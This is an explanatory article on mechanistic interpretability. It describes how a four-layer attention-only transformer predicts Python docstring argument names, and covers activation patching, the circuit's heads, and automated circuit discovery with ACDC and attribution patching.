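# The docstring circuit: how a four-layer attention-only transformer recalls Python argument names

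## What did Heimersheim and Janiak set out to explain, and how did they test it?

The docstring circuit is a group of attention heads in a small language model that together predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described it in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum in February 2023. They did the work in the Winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. Neel Nanda, who had trained the model they studied, supervised them.

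The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. Heimersheim and Janiak use "circuit" to mean a small subset of a model's components that accounts for a large part of one behaviour and corresponds to an algorithm a person can understand. Researchers had already found a few circuits. Anthropic had found a small one in many models that continues repeated text, and a team at Redwood Research had found one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name.

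### The model

The model, `attn-only-4l`, is one of twelve toy language models that Nanda distributes through TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research. It has four layers of eight attention heads each, or 32 heads in total, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 80% from web text and 20% from Python code.

The model is attention-only, meaning it has no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers with MLPs, which transform the information at one token position without moving it to another. Attention-only models predict text poorly and have no practical use, as Nanda acknowledges in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, but they are useful for studying how information moves from one place in a text to another.

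The model keeps a vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers have no other way to pass results to one another.

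An attention head moves information between positions. The destination position supplies a query vector, every available source position supplies a key vector, and the dot product of the two gives a score. A softmax turns each destination's scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_V x_j ,$$

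where $x_j$ is the residual stream at source position $j$, $W_V x_j$ is its value vector, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The sum stops at $j = i$ because of the causal mask, which prevents every head from reading later positions. Information can therefore only travel forwards through the text.

Attention heads in different layers compose when a later head uses an earlier head's output. In query composition, that output changes the later head's queries, and in key composition it changes the keys. Both change where the later head attends. Value composition changes what information the later head copies from the positions it attends to.

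Two kinds of head recur throughout the literature. A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and the current token is "Marie", it attends to "Curie" and raises that word's logit. It can do this because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has written, at the position of "Curie", that the preceding token was "Marie". The induction head's query matches that information, an example of key composition.

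### The task

Heimersheim and Janiak took their method of choosing a task from Nanda's list of open problems. They scanned the code data for passages that the four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer one, reasoning that such a gap might reveal a mechanism that needs more than three layers. Docstrings were the clearest example. A docstring is the descriptive text at the top of a Python function, and in one common layout each argument gets a line that starts with `:param` and the argument's name.

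The three-layer model's failure was a misleading guide to how many layers the task requires. The circuit seems to need only three levels of composition. When a reader asked about this, one of the two researchers called the failure a coincidence and expected a three-layer model that was wider or had more heads to learn the task. In the same exchange, Nanda suggested that the three-layer attention-only model may have had too little data or capacity. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs, but otherwise built the same way, can do the task easily.

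The following typical prompt comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which reused the task as a benchmark. Dots replace the filler descriptions, such as "pattern design".

```
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """...

    :param state: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The correct next token is `shape`. The names and descriptions are random words, so the model cannot predict it by memorising which arguments usually go together. Ordinary induction also fails, because the prompt ends on `param`, which was followed earlier by `state` and `size`, and the docstring has already covered both. The model has to find the last documented name in the definition and predict the argument after it.

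Heimersheim and Janiak use letters for the names that matter. A and B are the documented arguments (`state` and `size`), and C is the answer (`shape`). A suffix marks the occurrence, so B_def is `size` in the definition and B_doc is `size` in the docstring. The model makes its prediction at the final position, called param_3. The remaining arguments, here `files`, `obj` and `option`, are filler.

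### Three ways to get the answer

In the original form of the task, the definition has no filler before A, so the example would read `def f(self, state, size, shape, option)`. The model predicts the right token about 75% of the time on such prompts, and at least three different algorithms would succeed on them.

The first algorithm, which Heimersheim and Janiak call docstring induction, finds the name in the previous docstring line, locates it in the definition and predicts the argument that comes after it, so `size` leads to `shape`. The second counts lines, and on the third `:param` line it predicts the third argument, whatever the other lines contain. The third uses inhibition. It starts with every name in the definition, suppresses those that have already occurred twice, and ranks earlier names higher among the rest. With `state` and `size` suppressed, `shape` ranks highest.

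Putting `files` and `obj` at the front of the definition makes the three algorithms give different answers. Docstring induction still gives `shape`, but line counting now gives `state`, the third argument after `self`, and inhibition gives `files`, the earliest name that has occurred only once. A model that still predicts `shape` on such prompts must be using something like docstring induction.

Heimersheim and Janiak were "quite certain" that the model implements at least the first two to some degree. This surprised them, since either would be enough on ordinary docstrings, but they did not investigate why the model has both. From a brief look, line counting seemed less robust and less able to generalise than the other. They used the longer definitions for the rest of the study to isolate docstring induction.

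The model does worse on the prompts with filler arguments, picking the correct name in 56% of cases, against 17% for a random choice among the six names. Heimersheim and Janiak expected a drop, because the prompt is odd and its answer less clear. Competition between algorithms may also contribute, because the filler arguments do not stop line counting, and any part of the model that counts lines now favours a wrong name.

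Accuracy is a coarse measure for locating a mechanism, because a component can matter a good deal without changing which name comes out on top. The authors therefore scored each run by its logit difference,

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(C) - \max_{w \neq C} \text{logit}(w),$$

where $w$ ranges over all the other argument names in the prompt, together with any replacement names from the altered prompts described below. They worked out the maximum afresh for every run, so the strongest rival may be `state` in one and `files` in another. The difference is positive exactly when the correct name beats all its rivals. On the longer definitions it averages 0.5, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 1.65 times as probable as the strongest wrong one. That is a modest lead, and the circuit analysis is an attempt to trace where it comes from.

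### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Janiak mainly used activation patching, which replaces an activation inside the model during one run with the corresponding activation from another. Each experiment used a clean prompt, like the example above, and a corrupted copy that lacked a particular piece of information. They first ran the model on the corrupted copy and saved its activations. They then ran it on the clean prompt, overwrote one activation with the saved version, and measured the change in the logit difference. If the logit difference fell, the overwritten activation had held information that differed between the two prompts and that the output depended on.

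Patching the residual stream at each layer and position showed where the relevant information was at each stage of the computation. Patching each head's output at each position then showed which heads had put it there.

Researchers also call this resample ablation, to distinguish it from ablations that set an activation to zero or to its dataset average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer patching from a second prompt. It lets the experimenter change one feature of the input and hold the others fixed, and it tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

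Heimersheim and Janiak used three corruptions, shown here on the example with arbitrary replacement words.

| Corruption | Arguments in the definition | Names in the docstring | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | files, obj, state, size, **light**, option | state, size | The answer, C_def |
| Random def | files, obj, **river**, **glass**, shape, option | state, size | A and B in the definition |
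| Random doc | files, obj, state, size, shape, option | **river**, **glass** | A and B in the docstring |

Heimersheim and Janiak used the first corruption to trace the answer itself through the model. They used the other two to trace the clues that identify the answer, one for clues in the definition and the other for clues in the docstring. Every experiment used a batch of 50 prompts, with newly drawn random words for A, B, C and the filler.

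The choice of replacement word affected the results. Heimersheim and Janiak once corrupted `param` by replacing it with `arg`, an apparently harmless synonym, and were confused by the results until they realised that the model treats `param` specially. It also treats `self` quite differently from ordinary variable names. One of the two researchers later advised replacing words only with others of an equivalent kind, to keep unrelated effects out of the comparison.

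A patch with no effect is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. For example, a head that responds only to the word `param` has the same output in both runs, because all three corruptions leave that word unchanged. Swapping one output for the other therefore has no effect, even if the model depends on that head.

### Why the direction matters

Heimersheim and Janiak inserted corrupted activations into a clean run. At the time, it was more common to do the reverse and insert clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restored the answer. A reader asked whether the two methods would give the same results, and one of the authors replied with two hypothetical circuits.

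In an AND circuit, the output is right only if two heads both have clean information. Restoring just one of them in a corrupted run doesn't fix the output, so the experimenter misses both. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the output, which reveals that the head matters. In an OR circuit, one clean head is enough. Corrupting a single head in a clean run has no visible effect because the other still provides the information, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the right answer back.

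Heimersheim and Nanda later explained that patching corrupted activations into a clean run, or noising, tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. In real transformers, AND structures appear where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads back each other up. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, gives the same advice about which direction suits which structure. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers in training, supports both directions and uses noising by default.

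Docstring induction involves a logical AND because `size` in the docstring must match `size` in the definition. If Heimersheim and Janiak had randomised both copies at once, restoring only one would not have recreated the match. They corrupted the copies separately, leaving one intact each time, which makes this problem less severe in either direction.

Redundancy is a greater problem for noising, and the longer definitions also help with it. With the short definition, docstring induction and line counting both produce `shape`, so the model might still answer correctly with one of them disabled. With the filler added, line counting gives a different answer and cannot compensate for disabled induction. Backup heads within the induction mechanism could still hide part of an effect, though probably not all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case from another model in which the backup compensated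 for about 70% of the loss. As a direct check, Heimersheim and Janiak ran essentially all their experiments in both directions and published the plots that contained all the information.

### What the experiments leave out

Heimersheim and Janiak asked how the model selects the right name from the names in the prompt. They did not ask how it predicts that the next token is a name rather than a bracket, a comma or `def`.

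The metric and the corruptions both impose that limit. The logit difference compares names only with other names, so the effect of a component that raises all their logits equally cancels out. The corruptions change argument names but keep the surrounding docstring, so a head that only detects "this is a `:param` line" gives the same output in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the John-and-Mary task, where comparing the two names' logits leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name.

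Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can change because the wrong answer's logit changed while the right answer's did not, and that indiscriminate damage to the model can look like a meaningful effect. In a clean run, such damage would tend to shrink the correct name's lead, much as removing a real clue would. A drop in the logit difference therefore makes a head only a candidate, so Heimersheim and Janiak examined the heads' attention patterns to work out what each candidate was doing.

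## How does the model find the next argument name?

The model solves the task by comparing two copies of the last documented name (`size` in the example). Attention heads move one copy through the function definition to the position of `shape`, where it marks `shape` as the name that follows `size`. Another head moves a second copy from the docstring to the final `param`. Two heads in the last layer match the copies and write `shape` to the output.

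In the table, param_2 is the `param` just before `size` in the docstring.

| Head | Reads from | Writes to | Information carried | Where later computation uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | B_def (`size`) | Comma after B_def | `size` | Values of head 2.0 |
| 2.0 | Comma after B_def | C_def (`shape`) | `size` | Keys of heads 3.0 and 3.6 |
| 0.2 | param_2 | B_doc (`size`) | The previous token is `param` | Keys of head 1.4 |
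| 1.4 | B_doc (`size`) | param_3 | `size` | Queries of heads 3.0 and 3.6 |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | C_def (`shape`) | param_3 | `shape` | Output logits |

Patching supports most of the route. The last column is less certain, because Heimersheim and Janiak inferred the types of composition from how the heads behave and did not test each connection separately.

### Marking the answer in the definition

To follow `size` through the definition, Heimersheim and Janiak patched in activations from prompts where random words replaced A_def and B_def. Overwriting the residual stream at B_def before the first layer destroyed the model's performance, because the docstring's `size` no longer had a match in the definition. Overwriting it at A_def had only a small effect. The model therefore relies mainly on the last documented name, not on the sequence `state`, `size`.

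The same patch at later layers showed the information moving from one position to another. Before layer 1, the model still depended on the residual stream at B_def. Between layers 1 and 2, the most important position was the comma after `size`, and between layers 2 and 3 it was C_def. The residual stream at B_def almost certainly still contained `size` by then, but overwriting it no longer mattered, because patching detects only information that the rest of the computation uses.

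Patching individual heads identified two that fit these movements. Head 1.4 writes to the comma, and head 2.0 writes to C_def. Their attention patterns also fit, since head 1.4 attends strongly from the comma to `size`, and head 2.0 attends strongly from `shape` to the comma.

Heimersheim and Janiak call both heads fuzzy previous-token heads because they attend to the last few tokens, and sometimes the current one, instead of only the token just before. This may explain why B_def still had some effect alongside the comma in the patching results between layers 1 and 2. Head 2.0 could also have picked up a little of `size` directly from two tokens back.

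Head 2.0 copies what head 1.4 wrote, so this is value composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes value composition as creating a "virtual attention head", and here the pair acts much like a single head that moves information forward by two tokens. The process isn't specific to `size`. The same heads presumably mark `size` with `state` and `option` with `shape`, so that each name in the definition carries information about the one before it.

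### Bringing the last documented name to the end

The docstring route is shorter. Patching with random words in place of A_doc and B_doc showed that the model does not use A_doc. The prediction depends on `size` at B_doc before layer 1 and at param_3 afterwards, so a head in layer 1 must move the name directly from B_doc to param_3. Patching individual heads again picked out head 1.4, which attends from param_3 to B_doc.

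On the current token, `param`, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to `size` because that token followed an earlier `param`. Later heads then use the copied name to look up the argument name that comes after it, whereas ordinary induction would repeat it. On the commas of the definition, head 1.4 instead acts as a previous-token head.

Induction requires an earlier head to mark B_doc as a token that follows `param`. Heimersheim and Janiak believe that head 0.2 does this and that head 1.4 uses the mark in its keys (key composition). Of the heads on the main route, they were least confident about head 0.2. The standard corruptions could not reveal its role because they leave `param` unchanged. Instead, the researchers ran a quick experiment in which they replaced param_2, and they looked through the attention patterns of the layer 0 heads. Head 0.2 mattered in that experiment and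 had a suitable attention pattern, but they did not trace its role as fully as they traced the other steps.

### Matching the copies

Heimersheim and Janiak traced the answer using prompts with a random word at C_def. Overwriting the residual stream at C_def had almost the same effect before each of the four layers. After the last layer, only overwriting it at param_3 had an effect. So `shape` stays at C_def until layer 3, the last layer, where a head copies it to param_3.

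Heads 3.0 and 3.6 had the largest effects at param_3. Their outputs also depended on B_def and B_doc in the other patching experiments, as expected if these heads use both copies of `size` to find the answer. Heimersheim and Janiak named 3.0 and 3.6 argument mover heads.

For a definition name at position $j$, a mover head's attention score is, up to a constant scale,

$$s_j = (W_Q \, x_{\text{param\_3}}) \cdot (W_K \, x_j),$$

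where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. Head 1.4 has added `size` to $x_{\text{param\_3}}$, which affects the query, and head 2.0 has added `size` to the residual stream at `shape`, which affects the key. These are query composition and key composition. The score is higher where the two pieces of information match. The head then copies the name at that position, `shape`, and not the `size` information that led to it.

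The match is weak. Both heads attend to all the argument names in the definition, and give C_def about twice as much attention as each of the others. Because attention weights are proportional to $e^{s_j}$, a ratio of two corresponds to a score advantage of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. If the five wrong names received equal attention, `shape` would get two sevenths of the total attention to names, or 29%, and each of the others 14%. The heads would therefore write a mixture of all six names, with `shape` as the largest part. Heimersheim and Janiak consider this consistent with the model's small average logit difference of 0.5.

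The three levels of composition correspond to chains of three heads. In the definition, head 2.0 reads the output of head 1.4 through its values, and a mover head then reads the output of head 2.0 through its keys. In the docstring, head 1.4 reads the output of head 0.2 through its keys, and a mover head then reads the output of head 1.4 through its queries. The definition chain uses layers 1, 2 and 3, and the docstring chain uses layers 0, 1 and 3, so the circuit spans four layers even though each chain has only three heads.

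This account does not explain why the docstring's own copy of `size` does not interfere. If a name gets marked with whatever came two tokens earlier, a token shortly after B_doc might carry the same mark as `shape`, and the mover heads could copy that token by mistake. When a reader asked why they do not, one of the two researchers replied that the experiments could not answer the question, because such a mistake would be equally harmful in clean and corrupted prompts. He guessed that head 1.4 might act as a previous-token head only inside a function definition, perhaps with help from a layer 0 head that attends to `def`.

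### Choosing the latest docstring line

In the docstring, head 1.4 attends much more to `size` than to `state`, which is on an earlier line. Simple induction does not explain this preference, because both names follow `param` and so should receive the same attention from param_3.

This preference seems to depend little on the model's positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the positional embeddings of A_doc and B_doc before they reached head 1.4, the head's attention barely changed. The results were similar when they swapped the positional embeddings of the whole lines, and when they allowed for positional information that layer 0 heads might have passed on.

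The causal mask also carries information about position, because a later token divides its attention among more tokens. This matters for head 0.4, whose attention scores are approximately constant. If the scores were exactly equal, the fourth token would give the first token one quarter of its attention, and the tenth token would give it one tenth.

In the real head, the first token receives far more attention than any other. This token is a beginning-of-sequence marker, or BOS, which is the same in every prompt. Suppose its score makes its weight $r$ times that of any other token before the weights are scaled to add up to one. The attention it receives from the $i$-th token is then

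$$A_{i,\text{BOS}} = \frac{r}{r + i - 1}.$$

If `state` were the 31st token and `size` the 41st, $r = 10$ would give 25% for `state` and 20% for `size`, while $r = 1$ would give 3.2% and 2.4%. The extra weight on BOS thus increases the difference between the two lines from under one percentage point to five.

Head 0.4 copies a fixed vector from BOS and scales it by this attention weight. The amount of that vector at each position therefore indicates how far along the prompt the position is. Head 1.4 can then favour docstring names with less of it, again through key composition.

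To test the idea, Heimersheim and Janiak compared head 1.4's attention in four runs: one unchanged, one with the positional embeddings of A_doc and B_doc swapped, one with head 0.4's attention patterns at those positions swapped, and one with both swapped. Swapping the attention patterns reversed head 1.4's preference, and it attended more to `state`. Swapping the positional embeddings made little difference. This is strong evidence that head 0.4's attention pattern determines the choice of line. The further inference that the pattern itself comes from the causal mask rests on head 0.4's nearly constant scores.

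Heimersheim and Janiak compared head 0.4 to a finding by Nanda, who reported in *Real-Time Research Recording* that a two-layer transformer trained to predict the previous token without positional embeddings could recover the positional information.

More recent work has found the same principle in much larger models. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The rotary position embeddings in these models encode only the distance between two tokens, but attention still varies with absolute position. When the researchers removed the causal mask, the share of variation in attention that absolute position explained, beyond what relative distance explained, fell to between 9% and 35% of its original value.

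In these models the effect is concentrated in roughly the first 25 tokens, because adding a token changes the total much more when there are few tokens. The docstring names in the example come at about that point or later. But Ruscio and colleagues averaged over many heads, and a head with flat scores and a strong preference for BOS, like head 0.4, can keep a usable signal for longer.

### Heads 0.5 and 1.2

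The circuit also includes two duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to earlier copies of the same token. They improve the circuit's performance but don't carry a name along the main route.

Head 0.5 had large effects in the patching experiments. At B_def, C_def and B_doc, it changed the logit difference by as much as 1.1, more than twice the model's average lead. Heimersheim and Janiak found that it mostly just transforms the embedding of the current token. They replaced its attention pattern with an identity matrix, so that every position attended only to itself. The head could then no longer move information between tokens, and its output at each position was simply

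$$h_i = W_O W_V x_i.$$

This reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1. About 74% of the reduction came from the head's attention at B_doc and its effect on head 1.4's keys, and the reduction largely disappeared once the researchers ablated the heads outside the circuit.

Later heads seem to read a token's identity partly from head 0.5's transformed version of its embedding. Head 0.5 therefore appears in most of the patching results, and an analysis of only the direct connections between token embeddings and later heads could miss some of the information those heads receive. Head 0.5 re-encodes a name without moving it, so it does not really add a fourth step to the chains.

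Head 1.2 appears to reduce the mover heads' attention to names in the docstring. Most of head 3.0's attention goes to the definition, but a little goes to B_doc, which favours the wrong answer `size`. When the researchers varied how much head 1.2 attended to BOS from B_doc, the amount of this unwanted attention changed. Varying how head 1.2 split the rest of its attention did not affect performance.

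The proposed explanation is that attention to BOS distinguishes the two occurrences of a name. In the definition, head 1.2 divides its attention between BOS and the name itself. In the docstring, it also attends to the earlier occurrence, so it attends less to BOS. The mover heads can use this difference to favour the definition. Heimersheim and Janiak considered this effect plausible but minor. Corrupting head 1.2's output at the docstring names lowered the logit difference by only 0.12. Corrupting it at C_def lowered the logit difference by 0.20, while corrupting it at A_def and B_def raised the logit difference by 0.05.

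### Are the eight heads enough?

As a final check, Heimersheim and Janiak kept the eight heads described so far and resample-ablated the other 24. They then added heads back, and separately removed two heads from the full model.

| Heads left intact | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Eight-head circuit | 42% |
| Eight heads plus 1.0 | 48% |
| Eight heads plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
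| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |
| Random choice among the six names | 17% |

Heimersheim and Janiak write at the start of their post that the circuit recovers "up to half" of the model's performance. The circuit's eight heads score 25 percentage points above chance and the full model scores 39 above it, so the circuit recovers about 64% of the model's above-chance accuracy. The share is about 45% if the comparison is instead with the 72% accuracy that the model reaches without heads 0.0 and 2.2. They give no calculation for "half", so it is unclear which comparison they meant.

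Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 raises the full model's accuracy from 56% to 72%, so some parts of the model work against the correct answer on these prompts. In the earlier patching experiments, corrupting head 2.2's output also improved performance. A small set of heads can therefore beat the full model by leaving out harmful heads, so the 58% score does not show that eleven heads reproduce everything the model does. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) tested the same sets with average activations instead of resampled ones, using only prompts that the full model gets right. The eight heads reached 54% accuracy and the eleven reached 66%.

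The three added heads are less well understood than the original eight. Head 1.0 looks like another fuzzy previous-token head, and head 0.1 behaves somewhat like head 1.2. Head 2.3 attends to all the definition names about equally, so its attention alone cannot identify the right one. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seem to matter only when most of the model is ablated, so it is hard to say what they contribute in normal operation.

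The test kept every connection among the chosen heads, at every token position, so a head could have helped through a connection that the researchers never described. The test therefore supports the list of heads more directly than the routes in the table. It also provides little evidence that heads 0.2 and 0.4 belong on the list. Their relevant outputs hardly differ between clean and corrupted prompts, so the model would have done about as well if the researchers had ablated them too.

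## Can automated methods recover the circuit?

The eight-head test did not check the connections between the heads. Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, checked them with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that searches a model for the connections a task depends on. ACDC found most of the heads that Heimersheim and Janiak had found by hand and, at one setting, a very similar set of connections. But neither set of connections is enough to do the task well on its own.

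Conmy and colleagues divide the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric. They then decide which parts of the model to treat as units. Finally, they patch those units repeatedly until only the necessary ones remain. ACDC automates this last step and returns a list of connections, but people still have to work out what each one does.

### How ACDC works

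ACDC represents the model as a graph. For the docstring task, the nodes are the input, the output and the 32 heads, with separate nodes for each head's query, key and value. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output feeds into the second. Because each head adds its output to the residual stream, it has edges to the heads in every later layer.

The graph has 1,377 edges. Of these, 1,152 run from heads to the queries, keys and values of later heads, and 96 run from the input to the queries, keys and values of all heads. Another 33 lead into the output, and the remaining 96 connect the queries, keys and values to their own heads.

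ACDC removes an edge by resample-ablating a single connection. To remove the edge from head 1.4 to the query of head 3.0, it gives that query the output that head 1.4 produced on a corrupted prompt, while every other node still receives the clean output. Each kind of composition in the hand-made account can therefore be tested separately. The corrupted prompts had random argument names in both the definition and the docstring.

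Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the part of the graph that remains at some stage of the search. Running $H$ means running the model on a clean prompt while every removed edge carries its corrupted activation. ACDC measures the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, averaged over the prompts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_t G(t) \log \frac{G(t)}{H(t)},$$

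where $t$ ranges over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start with the full graph and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and remove each one provisionally, which gives a smaller graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Make the removal permanent if it adds less than a threshold $\tau$ to the divergence: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$. Otherwise, put the edge back.
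4. Continue until every node has had its turn.

Because the algorithm works backwards, it avoids keeping dead ends. If a head has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so the algorithm removes its incoming edges too.

A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. ACDC produced its smallest docstring circuit at $\tau = 0.095$ by removing 1,343 edges, and the divergence reached 1.2, more than twelve times the threshold.

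### The 37-edge answer key

To judge the result, Conmy and colleagues needed a correct answer to compare it with. Heimersheim and Janiak had described which connections they thought mattered, but they had no software for editing single connections in a transformer and could test only whole heads. The ACDC project had such software. Its authors turned the descriptions into a circuit of 37 edges and ran it for the first time. (They give the number as 39 in one passage, but their diagram and results table both have 37.)

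The table compares this circuit with the full model, the eight heads, and three circuits from ACDC. Two of the ACDC runs used KL divergence, and the third used logit difference.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
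| ACDC, KL, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Eight-head circuit | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 37-edge circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

A mean logit difference of −1.6 is poor, since a gap of that size makes the strongest wrong name about five times as probable as the correct one. The metric compares the correct name with its strongest rival, so a circuit that had no information about the names would also score below zero. For the same reason, the eight heads can average −0.62 and yet pick the right name 42% of the time. The 37 edges still do much worse than the eight heads.

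The gap between those two rows shows that the heads help one another through connections that Heimersheim and Janiak did not describe. The same effect can be much larger in other models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia language models and found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's nodes, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

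The 98-edge circuit performs best for its size, doing the task nearly as well as the full model with 7% of the edges. Conmy and colleagues also point out that it has 79% fewer edges than the eight-head circuit and beats it on both measures. The 79% probably overstates the difference, because it relies on a count of 464 edges for the eight-head circuit. Counted in the same way as the full graph, only 126 edges join the eight heads to one another, the input and the output. The count of 464 therefore seems to include edges into heads that the test ablates anyway. Compared with 126, the 98-edge circuit has 22% fewer edges.

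### Which heads ACDC found

At $\tau = 0.095$, ACDC kept heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, which, according to the manual analysis, carry or re-encode the names. It kept both argument movers, 3.0 and 3.6, so neither can fully replace the other. ACDC also kept head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added after their main analysis because it improved accuracy. They had not worked out where it fits in the circuit, and ACDC was the first method to show which other heads it connects to.

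Three of the eight heads were missing. ACDC discarded heads 0.2 and 0.4 because, as in the eight-head test, corrupting the argument names hardly changes their outputs. Conmy and colleagues left both heads out of the 37-edge answer key for the same reason. The third, head 1.2, has a small supporting role and reappeared in the 258-edge and 98-edge circuits.

ACDC also could not separate head 1.4's two jobs, one in the definition and one in the docstring, because its graph had one node per head for the whole prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak had patched each token position separately. The graph's edges can show that 1.4 feeds both head 2.0 and the argument movers, but not that it does so from different positions. Conmy and colleagues chose the coarser graph because splitting a prompt this long by position would have slowed the search considerably. They did split the positions on a shorter task,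 predicting pronouns in GPT-2 small.

ACDC also misses harmful components when it optimises the logit difference. Removing an edge that lowers the logit difference always counts as an improvement, so the search discards that edge. The full model does better without heads 0.0 and 2.2, so a circuit found this way can leave them out and misdescribe the model.

### Scoring against a human answer

Conmy and colleagues turned the comparison into a single number by treating circuit discovery as a classification problem. Each edge in the graph either belongs to the 37-edge answer key or does not, and each method either keeps it or removes it. This gives two rates:

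$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{edges kept that are in the key}}{37}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{edges kept that are not in the key}}{1{,}340}.$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are both low at a strict threshold and high at a lenient one. Plotting TPR against FPR over many thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a method that separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing.

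Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted for the task. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, balancing the circuit's accuracy against its size. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect and keeps the top ones. Both older methods select components instead of edges, which puts them at a disadvantage in an edge-by-edge comparison, so the researchers also scored all three methods by node.

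| Method | AUC by edge, KL | AUC by edge, logit difference | AUC by node, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.950 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.928 |
| Head importance | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.881 |

ACDC scores highest in every column, though its lead over subnetwork probing is only 0.022 when the units are nodes. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC did better on docstrings with the task's own metric, logit difference, but in their AUC table it scored lower with that metric (0.972) than without it (0.982). Their remark does fit the circuits ACDC found, since the run that used logit difference produced a compact circuit that can do the task.

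The results depend heavily on what replaces a removed edge. When the researchers used zeros instead of corrupted activations, ACDC's edge AUC under KL fell to 0.906, and subnetwork probing's fell to 0.428, which is worse than guessing. With zeros, the run at $\tau = 0.067$ on the logit difference kept 177 edges instead of 98, and its mean logit difference was −2.9. Part of the drop in AUC may come from the answer key. Zeroing an edge also removes information that is the same in every prompt, so it could reveal a real dependence on heads 0.2 and 0.4 that would be scored as an error under the key.

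An AUC of 0.982 is less impressive than it sounds because the key contains under 3% of the edges, which makes a low false-positive rate easy to achieve. A 98-edge circuit that included the whole key would have a false-positive rate of only 4.6%, even though 61 of its edges would not be in the key.

The larger problem is that the answer key itself performs badly, with a mean logit difference of −1.6. A high AUC therefore shows that ACDC agrees with two careful researchers about which connections matter most, but not that those connections are enough to do the task. The ACDC circuit that most resembles the key, with 34 edges, performs just as badly. The 258-edge circuit comes closest to the full model's output, yet at least 221 of its edges count as false positives. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that human answer keys probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

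### Faster methods

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests. That is manageable for 1,377 edges but slow for the roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual tests with an estimate for all the edges at once. If an edge carries the activation $e_{\text{clean}}$ in the clean run and $e_{\text{corr}}$ in the corrupted one, the estimated effect of corrupting it on a metric $L$ is

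$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} .$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, the change in the activation times the slope of the metric at the clean value. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), averages the estimates over the prompts and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values.

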